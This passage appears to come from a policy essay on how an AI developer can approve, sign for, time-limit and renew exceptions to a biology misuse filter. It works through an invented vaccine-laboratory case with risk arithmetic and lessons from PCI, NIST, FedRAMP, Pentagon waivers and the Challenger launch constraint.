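The control must also go "above and beyond" what other rules already require. PCI SSC gives the example of a company that fails to encrypt administrators' passwords in transit. The company cannot make up for this by locking out users after repeated wrong guesses, because other rules already require lockouts and a lockout would not stop an eavesdropper from reading the password.

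Under this test, the laboratory's offer to accept logging adds nothing if the developer already logs everyone's conversations and scans them for misuse. Only additional measures count, such as keeping the logs for longer or having a specialist read every conversation that touches on virology. However, PCI SSC allows a company to count a measure that is required elsewhere but not for the item in question. A developer that requires its own engineers to use hardware security keys could therefore require the laboratory's 200 users to use them too, and count that as a compensating control.

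Finally, the control has to address the additional risk of not following the rule. Without the filter, the laboratory's API key is more useful to a thief. Reviewers who read only the text of the conversations might not notice the theft, because a thief can ask the same questions as a virologist. PCI SSC suggests that a company waiting for a software fix isolate the vulnerable part of its network, let only the necessary devices connect to it, and monitor all the traffic that reaches it. The laboratory could similarly use a separate account, a key that works only from its own network, and a review of everything the account does.

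PCI SSC also bars companies from using a compensating control to make up for something they failed to do in the past. By that standard, Anthropic's search of the contractors' old transcripts could not make up for the missing filter.

Applicants must also explain on the council's worksheet how they tested the control and will maintain it. An assessor examines the control again every year, and nobody who helped design or implement it may assess it. A developer can test its reviewers by planting harmful conversations in the laboratory's logs and counting how many the reviewers catch in time.

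### A calculation for the laboratory

The figures in this example are invented. The laboratory has 200 exempted users. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is malicious or compromised in a given year, that each such user makes one harmful attempt, and that review stops 80% of the attempts. The developer tolerates at most 0.005 unstopped attempts a year from this laboratory.

The expected number of bad users is 200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 a year. Review misses a fifth of their attempts, which leaves 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 unstopped cases a year, or about one every 250 years. This rate is within the tolerance, but it would not be if the share of bad users were high enough.

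| Malicious or compromised users in a year | Expected bad users among 200 | Unstopped cases a year | Compared with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.004 | Below it |
| 1 in 8,000 | 0.025 | 0.005 | Equal to it |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.04 | Eight times as high |

At 1 in 1,000, the reviewers would have to stop 97.5% of attempts to bring the figure back down to the tolerance. Alternatively, the developer could cut the exemption from 200 users to 25.

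The share of bad users and the quality of review both affect the expected number of cases, but the developer can measure review quality quite easily. If it plants 100 test conversations and the reviewers catch 80, their true catch rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. At 71%, the laboratory would slightly exceed the tolerance even with only 1 bad user in 10,000. But the expected number of cases at 71% is only a little over twice the number at 87%. The plausible range for the share of bad users is much wider, so the decision depends mostly on how well the developer vets the laboratory and its staff.

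Vetting is also the part that developers seem to measure least. Anthropic published detailed results from its filter contest, but neither it nor OpenAI appears to have published an estimate of how many vetted users turn out to be malicious or compromised. Applicants to OpenAI tick boxes to confirm the sensible protections listed in its application terms, including periodic access reviews, background checks where appropriate and a named person responsible for insider threats. These confirmations are some evidence of good management, but an approver cannot tell from them whether 1 in 10,000 vetted users is malicious or compromised, or 1 in 1,000.

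The laboratory's own record would not settle it either. The chance of a year with no bad user among the 200 is 82% at the higher rate and 98% at the lower, so a clean year hardly distinguishes the two. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 8,000, the developer would need about 24,000 user-years without a case, which would take this laboratory 120 years. A developer with 10,000 similar users could reach that total in less than two and a half years by pooling their records, provided it noticed every case.

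A more practical way for the developer to test its vetting is to submit applications from fake laboratories and count how many get approved. This would show how well the vetting catches impostors, but not how many real impostors apply. For compromised accounts, the developer could check how often thieves steal keys from its ordinary customers, and assume that exempt customers are a more attractive target.

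A substitute can also satisfy a tolerance without being as good as the filter. Suppose, in the same calculation, that the filter stops 95% of attempts, another invented figure. At 1 bad user in 10,000, the laboratory would produce 0.001 unstopped cases a year with the filter on and 0.004 with review instead. The exception would quadruple the risk but stay under the limit. It would probably fail both the card industry's test of a similar level of defense and NERC's requirement that substitutes achieve at least a comparable level of security. The developer can still approve the request, but it should describe the decision as accepting extra risk instead of claiming that the controls are equivalent.

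### When the numbers mislead

A figure of 0.004 cases a year does not measure how bad a case would be. Most people who got harmful answers would presumably never manage to build a weapon. If one unstopped case in 10,000 led to an epidemic that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 0.4 deaths a year, and if one in 100 did, it would be 40. Nobody has the data to choose between these assumptions. An average also describes this risk poorly, because the risk will almost certainly cause no deaths in a given year but could cause a million.

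The calculation also assumes that bad users apply at random. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs. Such attackers would apply for exemptions because an exemption turns the filter off. Those who got through vetting would probably also be better than average at getting past reviewers. The 80% catch rate, measured on planted tests, may therefore be far too high for these attackers.

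The tolerance is also easy to misread. If 0.005 is the developer's limit for all its exempt customers combined, this one laboratory uses four fifths of it.

A qualitative case may be more honest than a numerical estimate whose inputs nobody can defend. When Anthropic explained why it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, it argued from what the model could do for a malicious user and how bad the result could be, without giving a probability of an attack.

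The laboratory could argue for its exemption in a similar way, by going through an attack step by step. An attacker would have to get into an exempt account, ask for help without arousing suspicion, collect enough answers and then use them. For each step, the laboratory would name the barrier and give evidence that it works, such as a failed attempt to use the key from outside the laboratory's network. A reviewer can check each of these claims, unlike a guessed rate.

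In a qualitative case, a fluent applicant can make thin evidence sound convincing. It helps to ask the applicant what finding would prove each claim wrong, and to have someone outside the project look for it. Rough numbers are still a useful check on the argument. Here the approver can ask whether anybody would defend a rate below 1 in 8,000. If nobody would, the developer can exempt fewer people or keep the most dangerous topics blocked for everyone. Blocking those topics limits the worst outcome even if the vetting is poor.

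## Who may sign

Four people should handle the vaccine laboratory's request. The requester is the account manager who deals with the laboratory. The safeguard's owner, who heads the team that runs the biology filter, explains what lifting the filter would change. An independent reviewer, here a biosecurity specialist who works for neither of them, checks the evidence. The executive in charge of preventing biological misuse then accepts or rejects the risk.

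### What fails when one person holds two roles

If the account manager who wrote the request could also accept the risk, they would get the credit for a satisfied customer, while most of the harm from a mistake would fall on people outside the company. Letting the account manager review the evidence is not much better, because anyone who overlooked a weakness while writing the request will probably overlook it again.

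The filter team knows the filter best, but it also has interests that could bias its review. It may defend the filter against every exception, or welcome an exemption that ends a stream of complaints. If the head of that team could also sign, the people able to change the setting could approve the change themselves without having to tell anyone else.

A reviewer who also signs has a reason to find the risk acceptable, because otherwise they must turn the customer away themselves. The National Bureau of Standards separated technical evaluation from approval in 1983, and the separation still helps. A specialist can report that log reviewers catch only 60% of planted conversations, and an executive can still approve the request, with a record of what each of them knew.

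A company of ten people may not be able to fill all four roles. Combining the requester with the safeguard's owner probably does the least damage, for example, when the filter team asks to take its own filter offline for repairs. Two other people should still review the request and sign it.

### The authorizing official

In US federal computer security, the senior official who accepts the risk is called the authorizing official. CSF Tools' *CA-6* reproduces a control on this role from NIST's security catalog, Special Publication 800-53. Under this control, an agency must assign an authorizing official to each system, and that official must authorize the system before it starts operating.

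The official signs a decision document that states whether the system may run, on what conditions and until when. The evidence comes in an authorization package. According to a NIST draft reproduced in OWASP's *NIST SP 800-37r1 FPD Appendix F*, the package documents how the security controls performed when assessed, and gives the official the information needed for a "credible, risk-based decision". Its main parts are a plan describing the safeguards, the assessors' report, and a list of remaining weaknesses with dates for fixing them.

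The official may appoint a representative to collect the documents, run the meetings and negotiate with the system's owner. Under NIST's *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018), the current edition of the framework, the representative may not make the decision or sign the document. Chief AI Officers similarly may not delegate their power to waive the rules for high-impact AI. At an AI developer, the executive's deputy could likewise do all the preparation concerning the laboratory but not sign. Without this limit, the executive could delegate the signing to somebody too junior to refuse.

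Authorizing officials typically control the system's budget or answer for the work it supports, so they usually want it to run, which limits their independence. The arrangement makes sense because the person who gains from the system also has to answer for its failures. It works best when failures hurt the agency itself, and less well for AI misuse, where the victims may have no connection to the developer.

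NIST's optional remedy is joint authorization, in which several officials sign together. *CA-6 Authorization*, a copy of the control with its enhancements, explains that co-signers from the same organization make the decision more independent. A stricter version requires at least one co-signer from outside the organization. Anthropic's largest safety decisions can similarly require approval from its chief executive, board and trust. An outside co-signer would probably be excessive for a laboratory's exemption, but makes more sense for the security of model weights, where a single mistake can be permanent.

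### Whether the reviewer can change anything

Bank supervisors have a useful standard for the independent reviewer, which they call effective challenge. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other regulators in April 2026, describes it as critical analysis by experts who know enough to criticize the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing and influence in the organization to get changes made. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative and agentic AI, so an AI developer would adopt the standard by choice.

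Expertise is the easiest of these to check. Whoever reviews the laboratory's request should understand both virology and how people get around filters, which may take two reviewers. An auditor can check independence by asking who sets the reviewer's pay and whether the reviewer's department has a sales target. The Federal Reserve warns about misaligned incentives between reporting lines. But it also holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review and not on the organizational structure, so putting the reviewer in a separate department is weak evidence of a good review.

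The main evidence of a reviewer's standing is the number of requests the reviewer caused the company to refuse, narrow or make conditional, which an auditor can count. If an influential reviewer would change one request in ten, the chance of seeing no changes in ten requests is about 35%, which means very little. In fifty requests it is about 0.5%, and the auditor should ask why the reviewer never changes anything. The reason may be innocent. For example, applicants may consult the reviewer early and fix their requests before submitting them, which drafts with the reviewer's comments would show.

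A developer can also give reviewers more influence by sending any request they object to to someone more senior than the intended signer. The reviewer doesn't get a veto, but an intended signer who is in a hurry can't overrule the objection alone.

Expertise and independence often conflict, because the people who best understand a new filter are usually those who built it. The developer can have these people answer the reviewer's questions in writing without letting them write the conclusion.

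### How high the decision should go

Lower-level managers can usually decide faster and with more knowledge of the case. A manager who works with biology customers may have read dozens of the laboratory's blocked requests, whereas the chief executive would see a two-page summary. Senior people also have limited time. If a developer receives 400 exception requests a year and each needs half an hour of review, a chief executive who has to sign them all would need 200 hours, or five full working weeks, and will soon stop reading them.

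Senior executives can decide more independently because they depend less on any one customer, and they can see how the accepted risks add up. According to Open Security Architecture's *PM-10 Authorization Process*, NIST assigns this wider view to a "risk executive" function, which works alongside the officials who authorize individual systems. A developer could similarly leave most approvals to managers while one senior person limits the combined risk they may accept.

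If the size of the risk determines who may sign, requesters can influence the choice, because they usually supply the estimate and can split a request into smaller ones. In the earlier calculation, the laboratory's 200 users produced 0.004 unstopped cases a year. If a manager may approve up to 0.002, four requests for 50 users, at 0.001 each, would all qualify. The developer should therefore add up the risk from all open requests and exceptions for the same customer and safeguard before deciding who signs. It should also rely on facts that are hard to misstate, such as the number of users and whether logging stays on.

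Duration is easier to verify than risk, and short exceptions are often safer. But a short exception to weight security may need the most senior signer, because a thief could copy a model's weights over a weekend. If repeated renewals go to a more senior person, someone who did not make the original decision reviews them. Requesters can evade this by calling a renewal a new request, unless the developer tracks the need behind each request.

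A committee brings in more knowledge and is harder to pressure than one person, but its members may rely on one another. Suppose one careful reviewer catches a serious flaw 70% of the time. Three such reviewers working independently would catch it more than 97% of the time. But if each assumes the others have read the file, and so catches the flaw only 30% of the time, the three together would catch it about 66% of the time, less often than the one careful reviewer. A committee should therefore either advise one named person who signs, or have each member record a separate judgment before the discussion.

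A developer could combine these methods as follows.

| Exception requested | Independent reviewer | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| One customer gets a looser filter on a topic where misuse would do limited harm | Policy specialist outside sales | Manager responsible for misuse in that area |
| A vetted laboratory skips the biology filter, with logging on and the most dangerous topics still blocked | Biosecurity specialist outside the filter team | Executive in charge of preventing biological misuse |
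| A team gets a restricted model before vetting ends | Security specialist from another team | Executive who answers for insider threats |
| The same users skip both the filter and logging, or an exemption covers more than 1,000 people | Biosecurity and security specialists, reporting separately | Chief executive |
| A model ships with a test for dangerous abilities unfinished | Evaluators outside the release team | Chief executive, after informing the board |
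| A partner hosts model weights on a less protected system | Outside security assessor | Chief executive and a board member, jointly |
| A customer wants answers on a topic where one answer could do serious damage | Not applicable | Nobody, unless the company amends the rule |

A request should also go to a more senior signer at its second renewal, or when the open exceptions to a safeguard together exceed the developer's tolerance. The 1,000-person figure is arbitrary, and a developer should set its own.

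Under this scheme, the laboratory's request goes to the executive who oversees biological misuse risks. An exemption for Anthropic's 50,000 contractors would have needed the chief executive's signature, but no one requested one.

### Urgent approvals and the autonomous weapons waiver

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless a weapon is exempt, as certain supervised defenses against incoming attacks are, it needs three senior approvals before formal development and three more before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research before development and from the under secretary for acquisition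 before fielding. The directive also includes a shortcut for emergencies.

They have to verify, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, that the weapon works under realistic conditions and that lawyers have reviewed it. In cases of "urgent military need", any of these four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review.

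The waiver covers the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the directive's separate requirements for testing and for designs that allow human judgment. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the previous version, explicitly barred any waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that wording, but another paragraph still requires the military departments to ensure that legal reviews take place. A waiver could therefore remove the senior officials' check that the legal review was complete, but the review itself would still be required.

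In other respects the clause is a poor model for AI developers. It does not define urgency, set an end date, or require compensating controls or a later review. The 2012 version listed all three reviewing officials as the ones who could request a waiver, but since 2023 a single reviewer can ask to bypass the others. The Deputy Secretary must still agree, which provides some protection.

The Department of Defense has set stricter limits on less important matters. Under a 2012 instruction, its urgent policy memoranda expired after six months unless an official approved an extension.

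Outsiders cannot tell how often the military uses the waiver, if it ever has. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Some weapons may have been in exempt categories, received waivers, or passed the review in secret. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. The 2023 directive calls for a written record whenever officials decide a weapon needs no senior review. AI developers could copy this requirement to guard against quiet reclassification.

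The directive may have changed since then. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. In mid-August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the department's new name, still showed the January 2023 version with no amendments.

The same memorandum contains a better-designed waiver for a different purpose. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the government's AI policy for national security, but allows exceptions where security requires them. An exception may last at most one year and must come with risk mitigation and closer oversight. Agency heads must report each one in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days, "without designee". The White House thus appears to let someone more junior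 grant an exception, while ensuring that the agency head knows about it and reports it under their own name.

An AI developer needs an urgent route too. If Lassa fever breaks out and a laboratory needs unfiltered answers that night, the executive may be asleep or on a plane. The developer should name alternates in advance and give them full authority to sign, so that nobody has to improvise a delegation during the emergency. Two people should approve the exemption, it should cover only the staff who need it, and logging should stay on. The setting should switch off automatically after, say, 72 hours, and a reviewer who took no part in the decision should examine it within days.

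Such a limit greatly reduces the exposure. With the invented figures used earlier, the laboratory's 200 users would make 0.02 harmful attempts a year, so the chance of one within three days is about 1 in 6,000, even if nobody reviews the logs. This estimate assumes that attackers do not seek out the urgent route. They might well do so, since faking an emergency is a familiar way to rush people past their checks. Staff should therefore call the laboratory on a number already on file, and they should not treat a missed deadline as an emergency. If a third of all approvals are urgent, the ordinary route is probably too slow.

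### Whether a personal signature improves the decision

Nobody seems to have tested whether named signers make better decisions about AI safeguards, so the evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of judgment. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of this research by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares how they reached the decision, and holds views they do not know. People who have already committed to a choice tend to put their effort into defending it.

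A signer does not meet these conditions if they know that the chief executive wants the laboratory as a customer. They come much closer if they expect questions from an auditor whose preference they don't know.

Accountability can also make people stick with the status quo. Tetlock and Boettger found this in a 1994 experiment in which participants made decisions about a drug that would help some patients and harm others. If the same holds for exceptions, requiring a personal signature would make a first request harder to get approved but might make a renewal easier, because by then the exception is the status quo.

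The largest relevant experiment had more encouraging results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability, or to none, for a ten-month tournament. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than those who were not, and those held accountable for their results did better than those held accountable for their reasoning. But forecasters find out whether they were right, while an executive who exempts a vaccine laboratory may sign for ten years without seeing any misuse, whether or not the decisions were careful.

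A developer can give signers some of that feedback by having them write down predictions it can check within months, such as how many planted conversations the log reviewers will catch or whether the laboratory will report a staff change on time. For rare disasters, the developer can only judge the signer's reasoning, so the signer should write a few sentences on why the risk is acceptable before learning what colleagues think.

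## End dates and renewals

The vaccine laboratory's exemption depends on facts that will change, such as who works there and how well the filter can recognize legitimate research. An end date should make someone check those facts again, but people use "end date" for three different arrangements, and only one of them turns the filter back on.

### What happens on the day

Suppose the exemption's date is 30 June and everybody involved forgets about it.

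If 30 June is only a review date and nobody holds the review meeting, the exemption remains valid and the filter stays off.

If 30 June is an end date only on paper, the approval lapses that night, but the filter stays off because nobody has changed the setting. From 1 July the laboratory has unfiltered access and no one has accepted the risk. In one way this is worse than a missed review, because anyone who counts the exceptions in force by end date will leave this one out. Auditors do find overdue exceptions.

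With technical expiry, the software stops applying the exemption on 1 July and the filter comes back automatically. The laboratory will notice within hours and complain to someone who can act. With the other two arrangements, if someone forgets to end the exemption, it continues, and the extra risk falls on outsiders who don't know about the mistake.

A technical expiry can fail too. If a scheduled job removes the laboratory from a list at midnight and the job crashes, the filter stays off and nobody may notice. A safer design has the software check the end date on every request and apply the filter unless it finds a valid one.

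Automatic restoration can also cause an outage. A program that sends the laboratory's questions overnight might record refusals as results, and a team could lose access to a restricted model while repairing a fault in it. A timer makes little sense for some safeguards. If a developer skipped part of a pre-release test, the timer cannot complete it, though the developer could withdraw the model. If a partner hosts model weights on a weakly protected system, the only quick remedy is to shut down the partner's copy.

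Advance notice prevents most of these surprises. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) starts the renewal process with a notice 180 days before a system's authorization expires. For a six-month exemption, that notice would arrive on the day of signing, so a developer might give 30 days' notice instead. The developer could also turn the filter on for an hour a few weeks before the exemption ends to see what breaks.

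A grace period helps those who still miss the date. FedRAMP, the US government's program for certifying cloud services, is using one to introduce new rules on security weaknesses. FedRAMP (2026) announced in June that the rules would become mandatory on 7 December. Companies that are not ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and all agencies receive notice of the plan. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

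The laboratory's grace period could be much shorter, perhaps seven days, and cover only staff with work in progress. The executive should approve it along with the original exemption, and it should end automatically. If an account manager can extend it, the exemption can in effect be renewed without anyone signing for it.

### Authorizations without an end date

Under NIST's framework for US federal computer security, an authorizing official can set a termination date, after which the system needs a new authorization. The official can instead put the system under "ongoing authorization", which has no termination date and relies on continuous monitoring.

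To qualify, a system must have passed a complete initial review, and the agency must have a working monitoring program. The official then signs a new decision, which makes clear that the old termination date no longer applies. From then on, the official reviews the risk at set intervals and immediately after certain events. NIST considers the switch impractical if a substantial part of the monitoring is still manual.

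Ongoing authorization thus replaces an end date with review dates, in return for better information. That trade is reasonable for a system whose weaknesses show up in scans. It suits the laboratory's exemption less, because monitoring may not reveal a patient attacker and because the exemption is no longer needed once the vaccine project ends. But developers should copy one of NIST's examples, in which a failure of the monitoring program can require a new authorization. If the log reviewers stop work, the exemption should not continue based on their earlier reports.

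### How FedRAMP treats deviations

Under FedRAMP's older procedure, a cloud company can file a deviation request for a weakness it does not intend to fix as required. FedRAMP's guide (2021) allows such a request if the weakness does not exist, if it is less serious than its rating suggests, or if fixing it would impair the system (an "operational requirement"). An approved operational requirement stays on the list of open weaknesses, and the company must reassess it "periodically". The guide sets no end date for the approval and no date for the reassessment.

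The agencies that use a service approve its deviations. FedRAMP (2025) describes how some groups of agencies do this through a comment period and recommends that it last two weeks. If nobody objects in that time, the request counts as approved. This saves work, but approvers who are too busy to read a request approve it by default.

The rules that take effect on 7 December increase the pressure on companies to act early. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), a company should reduce the danger from the most serious weaknesses that attackers can reach from the internet within four days, or within 12 hours for services in the highest class.

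The treatment of old weaknesses is more questionable. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires companies to label a weakness "accepted" if they have not fully mitigated or fixed it within 192 days. An overdue repair can therefore get the same label as a weakness the company chose to leave, even if nobody decided to accept the risk.

The company must explain why the weakness is accepted, but it no longer has to estimate when it will next reduce the danger. FedRAMP tells agencies that they generally need to review an accepted weakness only when it first appears, or when a change in their use or authorization leads to a new risk assessment. Labeling a weakness as accepted is still more honest than repeatedly postponing its repair date. An AI developer could use this label for overdue exceptions, but should require a signature each time it does so.

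### How exceptions accumulate

The number of exceptions in force depends heavily on how often signers renew them. Let *a* be the number of new exceptions per month, *T* each term's length in months, and *r* the chance that the signer renews an exception when its term ends.

Every exception gets one term, a fraction *r* get a second, *r*² get a third, and so on. The average number of terms is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*), so the average exception lasts *T*/(1 − *r*) months. Multiplying this by the number of new exceptions a month gives the number in force in the long run:

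N = aT/(1 − r)

The total builds up gradually, reaching aT(1 − r^k)/(1 − r) after *k* full terms. The table gives the results for ten new exceptions a month and six-month terms.

| Chance of renewal | In force after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Long run | Renewal decisions a month in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 113 | 120 | 120 | 20 |
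| 0.8 | 108 | 177 | 268 | 300 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 114 | 206 | 391 | 600 | 100 |

After a year, a developer that renews 90% of its exceptions has only 24 more than a developer that renews half. The gap eventually grows to 480, but the first developer's total takes about eleven years to reach 90% of its final level. AI developers have not been granting exceptions for nearly that long, so a low count today is weak evidence that a developer has its exceptions under control.

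At a renewal rate of 90%, the signers must also make 100 renewal decisions a month. If each takes half an hour, they will spend 50 hours a month on renewals, on top of the new requests. Signers who are short of time will probably renew more readily, which raises the total further.

The formula assumes that new exceptions arrive at a steady rate, that all terms are equally long, that nobody ends an exception early, and that every exception has the same chance of renewal. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose half of new exceptions cover brief needs and are never renewed, while each of the others has a 90% chance of renewal whenever it comes due. A developer that looks only at first renewals will measure a rate of 45%, and the formula will predict 109 exceptions in force. The true long-run number is 330, because exceptions that keep getting renewed accumulate. The developer should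 measure the renewal rate among all exceptions that come due, including those renewed before.

Shorter terms substantially reduce the long-run total of exceptions only if signers refuse some renewals that people still want. If signers refuse one renewal in ten regardless of the term, three-month terms cut the total from 600 to 300. But if exceptions end only when the need for them ends, about 95% will still be needed after three months, so the total falls only to about 585, while the number of renewal decisions almost doubles to 195 a month.

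### The Space Shuttle's launch constraint

A single exception can also become dangerous through repeated renewal. The joints in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets had rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the main O-ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, but the model used to justify earlier flights had predicted at most 0.090 inches. The backup ring was damaged too.

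According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and a Marshall committee imposed a launch constraint in July 1985. Under Marshall's definition, this barred any launch until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on that flight.

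Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight. The Rogers Commission counted six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last mission, and Mulloy testified that he waived it for that mission too. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

The same manager imposed the constraint and signed all seven waivers. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management. But neither the Shuttle program manager nor the associate administrator above him knew about the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness to fly.

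Mulloy also applied a test that was easier to meet than Marshall's definition. He told the Commission that the purpose was to make sure flights were "staying within our test experience base". Under this test, each damaged O-ring that did not cause a disaster made the next one easier to accept.

NASA kept flying partly because of a leak check at higher pressure, which was meant to prove that the main ring could seal. But the higher pressure could also blow holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damage to the nozzle O-rings rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Mulloy acknowledged that the leak check was one cause of the holes. This compensating control was probably making the original problem worse, but NASA continued the waivers.

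In December 1985 Thiokol, the company that made the rocket motors, proposed closing the O-ring problem in NASA's records while it was still testing fixes. A Thiokol manager testified that Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems closed, especially those open for six months or more. Mulloy and a colleague said they had rejected the proposal, but two entries in the problem report wrongly listed the issue as resolved or closed. Pressure to clear overdue items can easily lead people to close the record of an unfixed problem if that is quicker than fixing it.

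The constraint covered the nozzle joint, but a different joint destroyed Challenger. According to the Rogers Commission, the seals failed in the field joint between the two lower segments of the right motor. Enforcing the constraint would have prevented the launch, but repairing only the nozzle joint would not have fixed the field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if NASA's analysis was wrong for the nozzle, its analysis of the field joint should have been suspect too. Developers can apply the same reasoning to exceptions. If tests show that log reviewers miss half of the planted conversations, developers should reexamine every exemption that relies on those reviewers.

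### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the "normalization of deviance." She argued that the people involved mostly followed their procedures and did not knowingly gamble with lives. When a flight came back with damage, they analyzed it and judged it tolerable, then used that judgment as the starting point for assessing the next flight. Over several years, they came to regard a sign of danger as normal. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses the book's conclusions.

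Testimony from Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the final launch, supports this. He told the Commission that certain test results had been a "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". So although he was worried, he had found a reason to accept the earlier flights.

But the Commission's evidence also supports a criticism of Vaughan's account, which makes the disaster look like a shared failure to see the danger when some people saw it clearly. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the accepted position on the joints was mistaken and that a failure could kill people. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, believed the company should stop shipping motors, but testified that he had voiced this concern "not to the right people". The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers kept objecting after their managers overruled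 them. On this view, NASA needed a change of culture less than it needed a way for objections to reach people who could stop a launch. Vaughan's explanation seems to fit the years before mid-1985 better than the last six months before the launch.

The concept is also easier to apply after an accident than before one, because organizations often discover that a warning sign is harmless, and accepting it is then learning from experience. Four trouble-free renewals of the laboratory's exemption could be an example of the concept or of this kind of learning.

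### Rules for renewal

One way to avoid this trap is to require fresh evidence and judge it against limits set at the first approval. Suppose the executive required log reviewers to catch 80% of planted conversations. If they catch 65% at the first renewal, the exemption should not be renewed, and the standard should stay at 80%. NASA reviewed new data before each flight, but this did little good because NASA changed its standard to fit the data.

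The evidence should also show whether the laboratory still needs the exemption. The developer can run a sample of the laboratory's requests through the current filter. If only 60 of the 200 exempted users needed unfiltered answers during the last term, the executive can renew the exemption for those 60. Federal agencies have to certify each year that their waivers for high-impact AI are still justified. If nobody has decided by the end date, the exemption should end, unlike a FedRAMP deviation that passes because no one objected.

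Sending each renewal to a more senior signer would have addressed a clear failing in the Shuttle case, where senior managers didn't know the waivers existed. But it becomes impractical if most exceptions are renewed. If a developer grants ten new exceptions a month and renews 90% of those that come due, then in the long run 100 come due each month, and 90 of them have already been renewed at least once. That is too many for a chief executive to review, and the developer also runs out of more senior people after two or three renewals.

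A cap on renewals limits the total directly. In the same example, allowing at most two renewals reduces the long-run total from 600 to about 163. A cap works well when someone can remove the need for the exception before the renewals run out, such as a partner that has promised to move model weights to a more secure system. It works badly for a four-year vaccine project, because a six-month term with two renewals lasts only 18 months. The laboratory would then have to stop its work or present the same need as a new request.

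When an exception reaches its cap and the need is clearly lasting, the developer can replace it by openly amending the rule. For example, the amended rule could allow any vetted laboratory, not just the one that held the exception, to do certain kinds of virology under stated conditions. Nobody would then have to keep calling the arrangement temporary. But an amendment removes the end date, so the developer should set a review date for the new rule and have someone with authority over the original rule approve the change.

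That person should consider the risk from everyone who would qualify. In the earlier calculation with invented figures, one exempt laboratory produced 0.004 unstopped cases of attempted misuse a year. Forty such laboratories would produce 0.16 a year, or about one case every six years.

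## What audits found about temporary exceptions

No audit of an AI developer's exceptions appears to be public. The nearest evidence comes from government auditors, who have spent years checking how agencies handle security weaknesses they promised to fix or decided to tolerate. Most of these weaknesses are ordinary, such as missing software updates, but the agencies face much the same problem as a developer that has temporarily lifted a filter.

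### What the auditors count

When a US agency finds a security weakness, it has to write a plan of action and milestones. The plan lists the tasks to fix the weakness, the money and staff they require, and a completion date. If the weakness is still there after that date, the agency has missed its own deadline, but nobody has decided that the weakness may stay.

An expired authorization means the agency is running a whole system after an official's approval has lapsed. A formally accepted risk, by contrast, can be proper, as long as someone periodically checks that the reasons for accepting it still hold.

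Until 30 June, the vaccine laboratory's exemption is an accepted risk, and the developer may have done nothing wrong. If the filter stays off after that date, the exemption resembles an expired authorization. If the developer promised that a filter able to recognize vaccine research would be ready by March and is still building it in May, the repair is late.

Published totals often combine repaired weaknesses with those whose risk was accepted. TIGTA's *Security Weaknesses Are Not Timely Resolved and Effectively Managed* (2023), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reports that the IRS finalized repairs under 3,139 plans created since 2018. The audit's breakdown shows that this total includes 166 weaknesses for which an official had accepted the risk. The IRS had closed those plans without fully fixing the problem.

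### Repairs that miss their date

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the IRS had 2,555 open plans to fix weaknesses in August 2022. More than 500 plans were late, 23 of them for weaknesses rated critical or high. The IRS had known about four of those 23 since 2017.

The auditors then examined 401 plans in detail. The IRS had reviewed 291 of them (73%) later than its policy required. The files for 295 plans lacked required updates or a sufficient reason for a changed deadline. TIGTA chose the 401 plans by judgment instead of at random, so these results apply only to those plans. The IRS agreed with all four of TIGTA's recommendations.

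The auditors also recorded the status of all 4,370 plans the IRS had created in the main categories since 2018. This is the closest any of these audits comes to following a group of plans from the start. By August 2022 the IRS had repaired 68% of the weaknesses and accepted the risk of 4%. Another 18% were in progress, and 10% were late. The late plans made up 37% of the unfinished ones. Some of the finished repairs may also have missed their dates.

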